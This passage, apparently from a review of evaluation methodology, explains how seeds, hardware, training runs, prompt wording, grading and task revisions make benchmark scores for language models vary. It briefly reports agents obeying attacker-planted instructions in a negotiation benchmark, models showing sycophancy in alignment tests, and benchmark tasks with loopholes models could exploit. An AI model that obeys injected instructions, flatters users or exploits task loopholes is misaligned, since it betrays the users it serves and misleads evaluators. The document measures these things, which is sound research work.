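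Test size explains most of this difference. If answers are independent and marked right or wrong, prediction noise is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. It reaches that maximum when every question is equally hard. The maximum is 4.7 points for 100 questions at 66% accuracy and 0.3 points for 14,000 questions at 85%.

How much a score varies between runs depends on the number of items used to calculate it, which can be much smaller than the number in the whole benchmark. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf. Across three seeds, Qwen3.5-9B's main success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%. The rate at which it obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, which is based on fewer items, was 57%, 46% and 47%.

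Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), the image-generating model FUDOKI scored 60.7%, 59.6% and 63.3% on the 2,212 prompts of GenEval, which checks whether images match their descriptions. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.9 points, but the true value could be at most about 1.0 if the marks for each prompt were independent. Either the three runs overstated the spread or the marks were not independent. Neither explanation undermines the paper's main result, because its training method raised the score by about 30 points.

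A model's average score can stay stable across runs while many of its individual answers change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, ran LLaDA-1.5 ten times with one seed and ten times with different seeds. LLaDA-1.5 is a *diffusion language model*, which starts from masked text and fills in many positions in parallel over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. With the same seed, every run gave identical results. With different seeds, two runs disagreed on 12% of the answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, yet the standard deviation of the accuracy was only 0.8 points.

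The two figures are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a test has 2,000 items with two options each, and 240 answers change between runs. About 120 will go from right to wrong and about 120 from wrong to right. The two groups will typically differ by 15 or 16 items by chance, so accuracy moves by less than a percentage point. A user who cares about one particular answer may still see it change.

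On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, new seeds changed nothing, probably because the model wrote its programs by a procedure that apparently made no random choices. On PIQA, by contrast, Fang and colleagues used random sampling to choose among the options.

### Hardware and serving

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choices, but two runs can still differ. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidates for the next piece of text are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may change too. The order can depend on the GPU type (the chip that runs the model) and on which requests the software processes together. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not exactly reproduce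 even a seeded run when it processes requests in batches.

A model's text can change between runs without changing its score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, reports that the same prompt at temperature zero produced different text on repeat calls, but the verdict stayed the same in all four probes.

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, measured the effect on a whole benchmark, KoBBQ, which asks questions about people from different social groups. Some of these questions can't be answered from the text provided, and Han counted how often a model gave the stereotyped answer to them instead of "unknown". Repeating the evaluation at temperature zero on the same machine changed this rate by 0.013 percentage points, a net change of about one answer in 8,139. Switching to a different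 type of GPU changed it by 0.098 points, or about eight answers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The effect was larger in one of Fang and colleagues' tests. LLaDA-1.5 solved about 3.7 percentage points more of HumanEval on one type of GPU than on another, which is six tasks. More than half the programs differed in their text, and the outcome changed for about 10% of the tasks. On PIQA, the change of GPU altered fewer than 1% of the answers. This is the reverse of the pattern for seeds, which mattered on PIQA and not on HumanEval, so stability under one kind of rerun does not imply stability under another. (Some of the hardware effect may come from elsewhere, because the batch size also changed in three of the paper's comparisons.)

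Compressing the weights to save memory is a bigger change because it alters the weights themselves. One compressed version of Han's model answered 3.1 points more of the ambiguous questions than the original did, while another differed by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Evaluators who compare scores across such versions are comparing different models, even if the models have the same name.

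### Training seeds

A new training seed changes the score much more than a new decoding seed does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open-weight models to reason in Greek. The fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, so they spent several weeks treating the training data as the problem and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the training seed, and tested the models on the same items at temperature zero. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been trying to interpret.

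Most of the drop in the second run came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two runs. The model from the second run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks like an occasional training failure rather than symmetric noise. Because the other two runs are only 0.2 points apart, the standard deviation of 4.4 depends almost entirely on the second. If that standard deviation is accurate, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

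Scores vary much less with other training recipes. Gkountouras and colleagues trained their model three times for AMC and got scores from 75.7 to 76.4. Four training runs for AIME scored from 42.6 to 46.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Part of that spread is prediction noise, because answers are also sampled again for each new model.

Han compared all three kinds of change on one benchmark. Three trainings of the same recipe raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points. That spread of 0.68 was about seven times the difference between GPUs and fifty times the difference between reruns. Over three seeds, the share of ambiguous questions that the models answered varied by 0.2 points in the steadiest recipe and by 4.2 in the least steady. A developer therefore can't reuse an estimate of training noise from another project, or even from another recipe in the same project.

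### Why three findings seem to conflict

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, found that seeds hardly matter compared with item sampling. Wang's paired comparisons, discussed in the previous section, usually had more prediction noise than data noise. These findings measure different quantities, although they seem to rank the same sources of error in three different orders.

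The Greek study compares the spread in scores among newly trained models with the sampling error of a single score, which it puts at ±3.4 points on its 1,000-item test. If that is a 95% interval, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation among the newly trained models is about 2.5 times as large.

VANTAGE-Bench tests how well models interpret images and video, much of it from fixed cameras. Bhat and colleagues ran one finished model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviations on five tasks were between 0.09 and 0.42 points. The model ran at temperature zero, where the decoding seed has no effect, so this small variation probably came from numerical differences. The uncertainty from item sampling was much larger. The typical 95% interval was ±1.0 points on a task with 3,276 items and ±7.5 on one with 163.

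Wang compares two models that answer the same items with some randomness. Pairing their answers by item removes most of the data noise from the difference between their scores, but none of the prediction noise.

The earlier example of 100 items, with one answer per item, can reproduce the last two results. The table gives the variances. Its second row assumes that accuracy stays at 60% when the temperature goes to zero.

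| Quantity measured | Prediction noise | Data noise |
|---|---|---|
| One score, sampled answers | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| One score, temperature zero | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Paired difference, sampled answers | 0.0028 | 0.0002 |

All three rows use the same items, but data noise makes up all of the uncertainty in the second row and only a fifteenth of it in the third. Comparing two training recipes with one training run each adds variance between training runs. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, that variance would be 0.0039, which is larger than either kind of noise in the table, and adding items would not reduce it.

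### A seed that chose the questions

Han's evaluation program had a seed setting, documented as changing the layout of the answer options. Anyone who ran the program with several seeds would naturally have attributed the spread of scores to option order.

Han audited the program and found that the layout did not depend on the seed. The program calculated each layout from the item's identifier, and Han reproduced all 16,240 stored layouts with that formula. The program used the seed to shuffle the pool of items just before cutting each category to at most 2,000. Six of the twelve categories were at this limit, so 12,000 of the 16,240 scored items, or 73.9%, depended on the seed. The program gave no error message, and two runs with different seeds would have the same number of items in every category, even though many of the questions would differ.

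This mistake would have made the spread across seeds look like an effect of option order when it was data noise. It would also have led an analyst who assumed that the runs contained the same items to use a paired test on unpaired runs. Han's main comparisons avoided the second problem because the models in them answered the same items.

Han's statistical software now ignores the description of an experiment and looks at the stored item identifiers:

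- If both runs have identical item sets, it allows paired tests.
- If they have no items in common, it allows tests for independent samples.
- If the sets partly overlap, it allows neither and uses a resampling or permutation method that takes account of the overlap.

The reason for the third case is visible in the variance of the difference between two scores. Let model A answer n_A items and model B answer n_B, with n_AB in common. Let V_A and V_B be the variances of a single mark, and C the covariance of the two models' marks on the same item. If the items are otherwise independent, then

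**variance of the difference = V_A/n_A + V_B/n_B − 2 n_AB C/(n_A n_B)**

The last term is zero when the two sets share no items and equals the full reduction from pairing when the sets are identical. In the running example, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 points with no overlap, 6.2 with half the items in common and 5.5 with all of them. With half the items in common, a test for independent samples would be too cautious, and a paired test would have nothing to pair with half the scores.

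Discarding the unshared items is another option, but it can bias the result if items went missing because of how a model answered. One of Han's models gave no readable answer to 148 of the ambiguous questions. Han examined the raw text and found that the model had chosen an option in 42 of these cases, and the stereotyped option in 34 of those.

Han later tested option order directly by running that model on the same items in ten layouts. The model answered "unknown" between 92.6% and 93.2% of the time, depending on the layout. Han had set the pass mark at 93% in advance, and the model reached it in two of the ten layouts.

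### Seeds that repeat the same draw

A mishandled seed can also produce too little variation. vLLM takes a seed when the serving engine starts, and each request can also have its own. *Break Step* (2026), a paper on training models with their own output, explains that requests without their own seed share one random draw within each batch, and that the engine's seed fixes that draw across restarts.

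Within a single run this is harmless, because the answers to different items are still independent. But if an evaluator restarts the engine for a second and third run without passing a new seed, every run uses the same random stream, and the three runs are identical apart from small numerical differences. The standard deviation of their scores will be close to zero, which makes the model look very stable. Averaging the scores will not reduce prediction noise, because they contain only one sample of it.

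Passing the same seed with every request causes another problem. *Break Step* sent the same one-word prompt 64 times to an older version of vLLM, asking for 64 answers each time and passing the seed 7 with every request. Only 64 of the 4,096 answers were distinct, because each request reused the same random numbers. In an evaluation the prompts would differ, but the requests would still share random numbers. This violates the assumption of Wang's within-item estimator that the random choices on different items are independent.

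*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* avoids both problems by giving every answer its own seed, which anyone can reconstruct later. The seed is the run's seed multiplied by 100,000, plus ten times the item's number, plus the sample's number. The paper also keeps a separate record of the seeds that select items. A similar record would have exposed the confusion in the Korean benchmark.

An evaluator can detect copied runs by comparing the raw answers. If long answers sampled at a temperature well above zero match almost word for word, the runs are probably not independent. The cached judgments in Anand's study would have matched in this way.

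### Agents

Agents add sources of variation that a decoding seed does not control. An agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so a small early difference can change its later steps. The tools may return something different the second time, and a command may exceed its time limit on a slow machine.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the total effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. It tested six configurations with each of two scaffolds and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The solve rate varied substantially between identical runs, and the paper concludes that a 3-point gain on a single run could be chance. The ceiling formula supports this: with 500 independent tasks and a solve rate near 50%, prediction noise can reach 2.2 points for one run and 3.2 points for the difference between two.

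*AgentRewind* (2026) tested two models on 82 long tasks under four strategies for recovering from errors, and ran each combination three times from scratch. The share of tasks with the same verdict in all three runs ranged from 49% to 90%, depending on the model and the strategy. The marking program was deterministic, so it could not explain this range. The two lowest figures came from a strategy in which an outside monitor intercepts individual actions, and the monitor adds variation of its own.

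These shares give an estimate of the prediction noise. If an agent solves a task with probability p, three independent runs agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which equals 1 − 3p(1 − p). So p(1 − p) averages about 0.17 when agreement is 49%, and about 0.03 when it is 90%. On 82 tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score would be about 4.6 points at 49% agreement and 2.0 at 90%. Two teams using the same tasks and the same model could need very different numbers of reruns.

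*AgentRewind* names tool results and file system timing among the causes of disagreement, but it does not measure them separately from the agent's choices. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that does. It reruns the code from recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated environment, without calling the model, so any mismatch in the output must come from the environment or its settings. The recorded runs include all 71 failures from an archive of 147 runs. One version of the test uses a reconstructed seed and a limit of 60 seconds per step. Another also resets the random number generator before every recorded step, to show how much of the mismatch depends on the generator's state.

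A slow server's effect on a comparison between agents depends on whether it affects them all equally. If it makes every agent fail a few more tasks, it adds an additive draw term, which cancels when the agents being compared share the server. If only the agents that write slow programs exceed the time limit, the effect is a model-by-draw interaction and stays in the comparison. Neither effect cancels when one team tests its agent on a fast machine and another team uses a slow one. A change of evaluation software between runs, like the one the evaluation group METR made, is another possible cause of score differences.

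### What reruns leave out

LLaDA-1.5 solved 68 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in all ten runs with different seeds. The standard deviation across runs was zero, but the score still has a standard error of about 3.8 points as an estimate of performance on other tasks of the same kind.

Bhat and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the spread between runs for the uncertainty of the score. On the task of verifying events in video, three runs of their model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the 95% interval from resampling the 163 items was ±7.6. Someone who made that mistake would treat a 2-point lead as reliable. The AIME results show the same gap in a paired comparison. New decoding seeds moved the scores by about a point, but the 12-point gain from training had an interval from 5 to 20 points once Gkountouras and colleagues accounted for the choice of the 30 problems.

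Reruns also repeat every mistake in the setup. A wrong answer in the key lowers the model's score in every run, and so does a time limit that is too short for the task. If the model misreads an instruction in the prompt, it will probably misread it under every seed, and its low score will look stable.

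## Rewording the prompts

Reruns can't show whether a particular phrase in the instructions lowers a model's score. To test this, an evaluator has to keep the model and the questions fixed and change the prompt's wording, layout, worked examples or order of answer options. It is hard to make sure that the new prompt still sets the same task.

### Two early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the prompts' formatting. They wrote a grammar that treats a prompt as a series of labels (such as "Passage" or "Answer"), separators and spaces. The grammar can change a separator, capitalize a label or number the options with Roman numerals, but it can't replace a label with another word. They also kept the worked examples and their order the same.

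One study tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks. The gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 points and a maximum of 76. This gap grows with the number of formats tried. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 7.5 points over ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

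Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote more than 200 paraphrases per task, and a person checked each one, keeping 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyming word, the models' ranking varied quite a lot between paraphrases. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking, was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

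For 15 of these 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues also found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, and we can infer little about a typical pair from the one that disagrees most.

### Checking that the prompts are equivalent

Sclar and colleagues could assume that their prompts were equivalent because the words stayed the same. When the words change, someone has to check that the meaning hasn't. The easiest way is to have a program compute how similar the two texts are in meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues did this for reworded instructions to AI judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) and got an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1. However, the similarity of two prompts barely predicted whether a judge would give the same verdicts under both (correlation −0.11).

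They also asked people whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Having ten people do the judging themselves under the different wordings was a better check, because it provided a human baseline, which a similarity score does not. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

For ordinary benchmark questions, a change can also be checked against the answer key. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions and found five failures, for instance where the change had damaged a mathematical expression. But a question can pass this test and still be harder to read. In the paper's typo condition, each word had a 50% chance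 of being misspelled, and few evaluators would publish a benchmark with that many typos.

Careful researchers also miss mistakes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had swapped the meanings of its answers. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings therefore looked inconsistent. A program now checks that both prompts in a pair ask for the same labels with the same meanings.

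*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered it by only 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface patterns of words. But the loss of technical terms could explain much of the drop, because people learn Maslow's theory by its name. It would also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, since they had been answering correctly using terms that the smallest model, which scored 13%, did not know.

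### Shifts and reorderings

When models share a prompt, its wording can change their ranking only through the model-by-draw interaction, because the additive draw term shifts all their scores equally. Romanou and colleagues' results include both effects. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change. The table gives the average drops, in points, for five of their eight models.

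| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, so most of that drop is common to all the models. Padding, which adds a few spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the prompt, lowered one model's score by less than a point and another's by more than 20. Padding therefore changed the ranking of the six open-weight models more. Their rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 after extra spaces or split words, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks. With worked examples in the prompt, these correlations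 rose to about 0.95 and 0.73.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap among the six models, even between models that were almost tied. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the ranking changes may be prediction noise. They estimate that prompts explain up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers, but call this an upper bound for the same reason. Paraphrasing, the change an evaluator would be most likely to make, lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less.

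A rewording that shifts scores more doesn't necessarily reorder models more. The synonyms that lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points left the ranking almost unchanged (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.98). Rearranged sentences lowered scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by only 2.7 points, but τ fell to 0.87. This is partly because MMLU has about 16 times as many questions as the SQuAD sample. Also, 20 of the 23 models scored between 83 and 95 on SQuAD's measure of word overlap, so small changes in score could reorder them.

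*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found the 5-to-9-point effect by reproducing four benchmarks: MMLU, ScienceQA, SceMQA and MatSciBench. Prompt design had opposite effects on different types of task, so no single prompt is best for all of them. This interaction between prompts and tasks changes the order of models only if the models respond differently to the same prompt.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, looked for the same problem in research on the cultural values of language models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. Each question came with 30 versions of the system prompt, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated each question with ten seeds under one fixed prompt. For each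 model and question they calculated

**noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation across models**

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs. On a map that places countries by their values, changing the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.1. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models in the same direction, so the effect was partly additive.

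The ratio is strict by design because it adds the standard deviations of the two sources of noise. If the sources are independent, their variances add instead. With standard deviations of 0.6 each and a spread of 1 across models, the ratio is 1.2, but combining the variances would give 0.85. The ratio also describes only one answer to one prompt. An average over 30 prompts would measure a model much more precisely, provided the researcher regards the tones as interchangeable.

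Rephrasing has had less consistent effects on alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as dishonesty. A small experiment in 2026 gave 14 models 26 variations of a few prompts testing honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Neither a model's capability nor the extent of the rewording reliably predicted how much a score changed. For nearly all the models, sycophancy scores changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, but this pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, although that arguably changes the question. With only two or three base prompts per test and four repeats per variation, the experiment could not distinguish irregular effects from noise.

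### The grading objection

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the grading. Suppose the correct answer is B and a model writes "the second option". A grading program that searches for the letter B will mark this wrong. A prompt that leads to more answers like this will lower the score even if the model answers just as many questions correctly.

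The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. It compared conventional grading with an AI judge that read each answer and decided whether it matched the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, for four open-weight models on the first three benchmarks and for all seven models on MATH.

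| Benchmark | Conventional grading | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional program, which recognises different ways of writing the same expression, did as well as the judge, so good grading doesn't require a language model.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading on the multiple-choice tests, though. The conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, while the judge read the model's written answer. Either the new way of obtaining answers or the new way of marking them could have produced the improvement. Some sensitivity to wording also remained. When human graders marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates, only 52% of the questions got the same mark every time. As with new decoding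 seeds, an average can hide such changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy and rough rankings stayed stable.

The two early experiments are vulnerable to this objection. Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked options by probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks. Rigid grading is still a problem for newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a standard program failed to find an answer in 25% of Llama 3 8B's responses to GPQA, but in only 1% of Falcon 3 7B's. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the main search pattern worked on over 95% of answers from most models but only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a set of linguistics problems, simple formatting repairs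 raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 but didn't change the scores of models with tidy answers. These failures can easily change a ranking because they affect some models much more than others.

These three papers show that rigid grading distorts scores, but they don't show how much of the effect of rewording it explains. Kostić and colleagues tested this more directly by grading the same SQuAD answers in three ways. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points under exact matching, 3.4 under word overlap and 1.8 under a measure of similarity in meaning. The most lenient grading therefore removed more than half of the drop, but partly because partial credit pushes most scores above 90, which leaves less room for differences.

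The objection therefore seems largely right for paraphrased instructions, which also had little effect on most models in Romanou and colleagues' tests. It is less convincing for typos, which lowered even the strongest models' scores by several points in those tests, although the models only had to give a letter. Small models lost many points when prompts were padded, and this may be partly because they failed to answer in the requested form.

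*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a sensible compromise for multiple-choice questions. A program looks for the answer first, and a judge reads only the responses that the program can't interpret. The benchmark records which method produced each mark, and leaves out answers that neither method can read instead of counting them as wrong. This could favour a model that gives unreadable answers mostly to hard questions, so readers need to know how many answers the benchmark left out.

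### Rewording the judge's instructions

If an AI judge replaces the grading program, the judge's own prompt becomes part of the draw. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect on 25 judges with 880 items. Each judge marked each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. This separates the effect of the wording from the judge's own randomness:

**change from rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between exact repeats**

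Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two by more than the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, was in rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. A judge that answers yes or no by coin toss agrees with itself half the time under any wording, so the subtraction gives zero and the judge looks robust. The researchers therefore don't interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 0.90. They also treated judges from the same company as related evidence, and two of their four claims did not hold under that stricter analysis.

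Subasic and colleagues tested five wordings with five judge models and found much larger effects. Agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. They report an overall agreement of 0.24 across wordings, although their results by judge and task average 0.40. Both figures are far below the 0.80 for people.

A ranking can be stable even when agreement on individual marks is low. When judges scored chat answers from 1 to 10, agreement across wordings (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.28, but the order of four models never changed on one set of dialogues. Kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, so if a new wording raises every model's scores by one point, it falls sharply but the order stays the same. Agreement was higher (0.47) when judges marked factual answers for correctness, yet on one dataset models changed rank in 43% of comparisons. The four models were probably close together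 on these questions, so small differences in how a new wording affected each model's scores were enough to reorder them.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges pick the better of two answers to each of ten questions, with 20 trials under each of two prompt wordings. The same answer won the majority under both wordings on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. Ten questions are too few to estimate well how often the wordings disagree, but repeating one wording would not have revealed the disagreement.

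### Several answers in one prompt

Evaluators often save money by asking a judge to mark a batch of answers in one prompt. Each verdict may then depend on the answers and verdicts before it. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals just after a rejection and 66.6% just after an acceptance.

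Some of this gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no effect on the judge. An accepted proposal is usually a good one, so the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, of the gap. Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and an acceptance still made the next one less likely for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect extended over the previous three verdicts. Judges were also stricter in some batches than in others.

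The usual remedy is to shuffle the order many times and average the verdicts for each item. Li and Ding prove that, under mild conditions, this works for finding the best item, because every item appears in the same mix of positions and alongside the same mix of neighbours. They recommend a balanced set of orders, in which each item follows every other item equally often, to get the same accuracy from fewer batches.

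Shuffling is not enough to compare the average quality of two groups, such as the outputs of two methods. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance equal an item's quality plus 1, because the context makes the judge lenient. Method A produces two items of quality 0, and method B produces one of quality 2 and one of quality −2. The average quality is the same, but the judge will accept 73% of A's items and 61% of B's. Without the extra 1, both rates would be 50%. With more batches, the evaluator would only measure the misleading difference more precisely. To correct for this, Li and Ding estimate quality with a model that includes the previous verdict, whether the item comes first, and the strictness of each batch. The correction matters for comparing quality on the log-odds scale. An evaluator who only wants to know how many items this judge would accept in such batches can use the raw acceptance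 rates.

### Which prompts count as draws

A prompt is a fixed part of the test when the conclusion is about that prompt. A company that will use one system prompt in its product should test models with that prompt, and how scores vary across other wordings is irrelevant to its choice. Typos are also a fixed condition when the test measures how well models handle careless writing. The evaluator then reports the score with typos separately rather than averaging it with the ordinary score.

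When the conclusion is about general ability, the wording is one draw from many possible wordings, and the evaluator needs several to estimate its effect. Suppose the interaction between model and wording has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model. With one shared wording, this interaction adds a standard error of 2√2, or 2.8 points, to the difference between two models. Averaging over ten independently chosen wordings reduces this to 0.9. The evaluator can then use Messing's variance framework to determine whether more wordings or more items would help more. Comparing a model with a pass mark, as Han did, requires more caution, because the effect a wording has on all models alike does not cancel.

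Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the best way to summarize scores across wordings also depends on the user. Someone developing a general model may care about the average, while someone building a product can look for each model's best prompt and compare the models using those. The final comparison then needs items that weren't used in the search, because trying many prompts can produce a good score by luck. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that the right choice among about 40 prompts per task could put any of six text-embedding models first, including models that came last under the default prompt.

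## Replacing the questions

To find out whether a model was lucky in the choice of questions, an evaluator has to write new questions that measure the same thing and run the same models on them. Rewording the old questions isn't enough, because their content stays the same. Good questions take a lot of work to write, so few people have done this, and the results differ a lot. On a rebuilt image test, every model lost accuracy and the ranking hardly changed. On a revised set of software tasks, one model's score fell by more than half while another's rose by more than half.

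### METR's revised task suite

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to do each task against the clock, and a task's length is the time they typically need. (For some tasks METR only has an expert's estimate.) A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. METR finds it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

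**log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026 METR published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The suite had grown from 170 tasks to 228. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human completion time of 53 and left 102 unchanged. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

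METR's list of changes gives both estimates for seven models, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, or 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

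The seven changes in horizon, averaged as ratios, amount to a fall of only 4%, so almost all of the revision is model-by-draw interaction, with some noise. For example, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. If the new tasks had simply been harder for their length, every horizon would have shrunk, in the simplest case by the same factor, which is an additive draw term on a logarithmic scale. The trend line would then have moved down, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, would have stayed the same.

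An error in the human times can shift all the horizons nearly uniformly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long people need. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

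METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. This difference could easily affect old and new models differently. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours. If the revised suite's short tasks are a little harder for their length and its long tasks a little easier, GPT-4's horizon will fall and GPT-5's will rise. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

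GPT-4's fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may represent only a slight loss of measured ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that, among those that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Within that range, a small change in a model's success rate can correspond to a large change in its horizon. This doesn't explain why other models' horizons rose.

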